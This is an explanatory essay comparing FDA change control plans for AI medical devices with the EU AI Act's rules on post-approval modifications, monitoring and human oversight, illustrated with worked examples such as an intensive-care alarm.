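The American version is the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA proposed in 2019 and Congress wrote into law in 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), reissues its 2024 guidance of the same title. Both describe a plan with three parts. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists examples from the reissue, and they match those in the 2024 text.

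In the description of modifications, the company lists the specific changes it intends to make and how well the device must perform after each. The FDA wants a short list of changes that the company can test. Retraining on more data of the same kind or adding support for a new make of scanner can qualify. The device must keep its intended use. The company also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA will consider plans for versions that differ between hospitals, so the same patient could get different results from the same product at two hospitals.

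The modification protocol covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The company sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from the engineers who train the model. It should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the latest version, because small losses could otherwise add up. If a new version can pass while catching two fewer emergencies per 100 than the one before, a device that started by catching 90 per 100 could be down to 80 after five updates.

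A company should not release a version that fails its test. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) points out that the company may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Retesting is sensible if, for example, a data file was corrupt. But each new attempt on the same data gives a poor version another chance to pass by luck. The FDA asks companies how they will prevent bias when they reuse test data.

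The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks, including the risk of bias, of each change and of all the changes together. Two changes that are harmless on their own can cause problems in combination. For example, if one update lets a skin-lesion program accept photographs from cheaper phones and another trains it to notice fainter lesions, the program might mistake the grain in a photograph for a lesion.

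A company that departs from its plan may be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which the FDA can seize. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

### An alarm in intensive care

One of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and oxygen level and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the model's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches) stays within a set margin of the original's.

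The FDA uses letters in place of numbers. Suppose the original version catches 90 per cent of emergencies and the margin is three points, so the company must show that the new version catches more than 87 per cent. If the new version catches 180 of 200 test emergencies, its rate is also 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval extends down to about 86, so it fails. If it catches 540 of 600, the lower bound is just above 87.5 per cent and it passes. The company may therefore need to wait for more emergency cases even if the model is ready.

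If the new version passes and gives significantly fewer false alarms, the company updates the labelling, tells users and records the change, but doesn't need to make a new submission.

In the FDA's second scenario, retraining leaves false alarms and sensitivity unchanged, but the company notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins and wants to advertise this. The plan did not mention prediction or any method of testing it, so the company must make a new submission.

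This is a sensible place to draw the line, because the alarm would mean something different to the staff. A nurse who hears the old alarm expects to find a patient in trouble. If she hears an early warning and finds the patient stable, she may take it for another false alarm and respond more slowly to the next one.

The retraining that the plan allows can also cause errors she doesn't expect. Two versions might each catch 90 emergencies out of 100 but have only 80 in common. The new one would then miss ten patients the old one would have caught, a backward compatibility of 0.89, even though its sensitivity is the same. The FDA asks companies about high-risk groups of patients and known difficult cases, which should reveal some of these new errors. It also asks how a modification might affect clinical usability, but lets the company decide what testing that requires.

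### What users learn about updates

According to the FDA, the labelling should state that the device uses machine learning, that it has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how to use it. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The FDA also asks companies to consider whether users will see the version number beside each result, whether they can decline an update, and whether the company can go back to an earlier version. The answers can differ between devices.

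Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues looked at the plans that companies have made, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. About three-quarters of the plans included a way of notifying users. Of those, 70 per cent used the labelling or instructions, 33 per cent used a notice in the software, and 30 per cent used direct correspondence. Some used more than one method.

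Revised instructions may be enough for a hospital's equipment manager, but a nurse on a night shift is unlikely to read them. People in the experiment with Civil War photographs could not tell when the model had changed, even while looking at its results. A notice on the screen would reach the nurse when she needs it, but only about a third of these companies planned one.

Dabek and colleagues found a plan for future changes for only 43 (5.4 per cent) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. The opportunity may be smaller than it seems, because the final guidance came out only in December 2024 and some manufacturers may have had no significant changes in mind.

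The work of preparing a plan probably matters too. Lawyers quoted in *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* (Eglovitch, 2025) warned companies not to underestimate the time it takes. The law firm Ropes & Gray doubted whether so much advance work would make later changes any faster.

### Measuring drift after sale

A change control plan covers changes that the company makes. A device's performance can also drift when the company changes nothing, and someone has to measure that drift. A company can name drift in its plan as a trigger for retraining, and the FDA expects companies with plans to monitor their devices, but most authorised AI devices have no plan. All manufacturers must report adverse events, such as an injury that a device may have caused, but a slow fall in sensitivity from 90 to 84 per cent might never produce an event that anyone blames on the software.

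In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, with comments due that December. Congress also ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor devices after sale. The Congressional Research Service described both steps in June 2026 but mentioned no monitoring rule resulting from them. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the FDA to identify the powers it lacks, but others think its existing powers are enough.

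### The EU AI Act on changes after approval

The strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in credit scoring, hiring and courts and, under the Act as passed, AI in many medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, is the deployer.

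Under the EU AI Act, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to systems that keep learning after sale don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and documented them.

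Suppose a developer sells a bank a credit model that retrains every month on new repayments. If the developer documented the retraining and how far the model's performance may change, each month's version can go straight into use. If the developer then adapts the model to rank job applicants, the model needs a new assessment because its purpose has changed.

The European rules require less outside review than the American ones. FDA staff read a company's plan and can reject it, while under the AI Act, providers themselves assess most systems used in fields such as credit and hiring. A provider could therefore write a vague plan that covers almost any later change, and outsiders might not examine it until something went wrong.

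Article 15 addresses feedback loops by requiring providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will affect the data the system later learns from. For example, a lender sees repayments only from people it has accepted. If its model wrongly rejects most applicants from one town, the lender collects little of the evidence that would correct the mistake. The duty does not cover fixed formulas, although a feedback effect can also develop around them, as may have happened when mortgage lenders stopped looking beyond the credit score.

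The EU AI Act has stricter monitoring requirements than American law. Under Article 72, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Deployers must monitor how the system works in practice and tell the provider about any risks they find.

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

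The Act as passed also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to avoid redesigning an old model, even if it has drifted. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

### Whether people can oversee a system

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override its output and stop it. Overseers should also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The deployer must choose people with the training and authority to do this.

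Making users aware of automation bias is probably the weakest of these protections. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that the monitor could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A provider can easily warn users about automation bias, but there is little reason to think a warning would have helped these students much.

Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that rely on human oversight and argued that people can't do what the policies ask of them. They follow wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse. Green thinks such policies also do harm, because they make a flawed tool look safe and let the agency blame the employee who was supposed to catch the tool's mistakes. He wants agencies to show evidence that their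 form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) agree that lawmakers often add a person carelessly. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers worry about something an algorithm does badly, add a human who is supposed to do it better, and forget that the two will affect each other. The three law professors disagree about how far to trust people or algorithms, but they all recommend that lawmakers decide what the person is for and then regulate the person and the machine as one system.

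A person might be involved in an algorithmic decision to correct errors, to take responsibility, to treat the subject of the decision with dignity, or to slow the process down. These roles can require different arrangements. Someone who corrects errors needs time and information that the algorithm doesn't have, and may do better to form an opinion before seeing the score. Taking responsibility requires the power to refuse, but may require little technical knowledge. A Kentucky judge with a few minutes on the phone could take responsibility for a bail decision but would have struggled to correct the score.

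Crootof and colleagues point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models for regulation, and draw lessons about the design of the equipment, the people who use it and the organisations they work in. They present the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an "anti-example". The final Act lists the abilities that overseers need, but it leaves providers and deployers to do much of the practical work of making sure overseers have them.

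The two sides differ mainly on whether good design can make people capable of the job. The overrides in Allegheny County suggest that it sometimes can, since staff who had the families' files often made good decisions despite wrong scores. But nobody had designed those conditions as a safeguard, and most of the policies Green reviewed would not have guaranteed them. Green's demand for evidence beforehand fits with Crootof and colleagues' demand for a defined role, because an agency can't test whether oversight works until it has decided what the overseer should do.

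Updates make an overseer's job harder, a problem that neither proposal focuses on. Even a planned change that requires no new assessment can make her experience out of date, so the evidence that she can do her job would need updating along with the model.

### Changes that the rules miss

Both the American plan and the European definition of a substantial modification concern changes to the system, but the way people respond to a system can also change. Suppose the intensive-care alarm catches 90 emergencies out of 100 and nurses respond promptly to 80 per cent of its correct alarms, so 72 patients get quick help. If a year of false alarms lowers the nurses' prompt response rate to 60 per cent, only 54 patients get quick help. The model and its 90 per cent sensitivity are unchanged, so the manufacturer has no modification to submit.

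The monitoring duty in the EU AI Act might cover how nurses respond to a system's alarms, because the Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the purpose of an alarm is to get help to patients. But a provider could just as easily decide that the purpose is to detect emergencies and leave the nurses' response to the hospital.

Congress has excluded some software that advises doctors from the device rules, provided that the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption relies on doctors checking the advice when they can, an assumption much like the one Green disputes. Hospital staff responding to sepsis alerts may have little time to check anything. Scores for judges, lenders and child-welfare agencies are not medical devices, so the FDA has no authority over them. The European Act covers several such uses, but a simple points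 checklist like the one Kentucky used might not count as AI.

General chatbots are a larger omission, at least by number of users. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. In March it gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which is not an approval. In slides on such devices, the FDA says it could require a plan for monitoring their performance after sale. But people who ask an ordinary chatbot about chest pain are usually using a product that its developer doesn't sell as a medical device.

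The European Act puts separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models, mostly concerning documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, serious risks. These duties would not have required OpenAI to tell Leila, the shop owner, that a different model was now editing her letters.

Neither set of rules does much for people scored by an earlier version of a system. The FDA asks companies whether they will run old patients' data through an updated model, make the new results available, and tell people about clinically important differences. Rerunning the data could identify patients like those who received backdated waiting time for a kidney. But the question is in an appendix to nonbinding guidance, and a company may answer no.

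In Europe, a provider that discovers its system doesn't comply with the law must fix or withdraw it and tell deployers. People can also ask for an explanation of certain decisions made using a high-risk system. Neither rule requires a bank to reconsider a loan it refused last year. The bank might not be able to, because a system's automatic logs generally have to be kept for only six months.

### Delay as a cost of review

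Developers object that review delays corrections that would help patients. During consultation, device makers asked the FDA to let them add change control plans through a simpler submission, called a special 510(k), and the agency refused. The agency encourages companies to discuss their plans with its staff before applying, but Ropes & Gray warns that this could produce inconsistent advice and discourage some companies.

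The objection is strongest for problems that nobody foresaw. A company can plan to retrain a model every year, but it can't plan the repair of a fault it hasn't imagined. Some urgent repairs avoid the delay, because a change that only restores a device to its approved specification often doesn't need a new submission. A company can also return to an earlier version if it kept one that works. Neither option helps much if patients have changed and every existing version is out of date.

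The value of review depends on how often corrections go wrong and how long the mistakes last. Suppose review takes five months, and nine in ten corrections to the intensive-care alarm work as intended, each preventing four missed emergencies a month across all the hospitals that use it. The other one in ten causes ten more missed emergencies a month, and review would catch it. Releasing corrections immediately then prevents an average of 18 missed emergencies per correction during the five months, but adds an average of one for every month that a bad correction would go unnoticed. Hospitals are better off without review if they would notice a bad correction within 18 months, but should wait for review if they would take longer.
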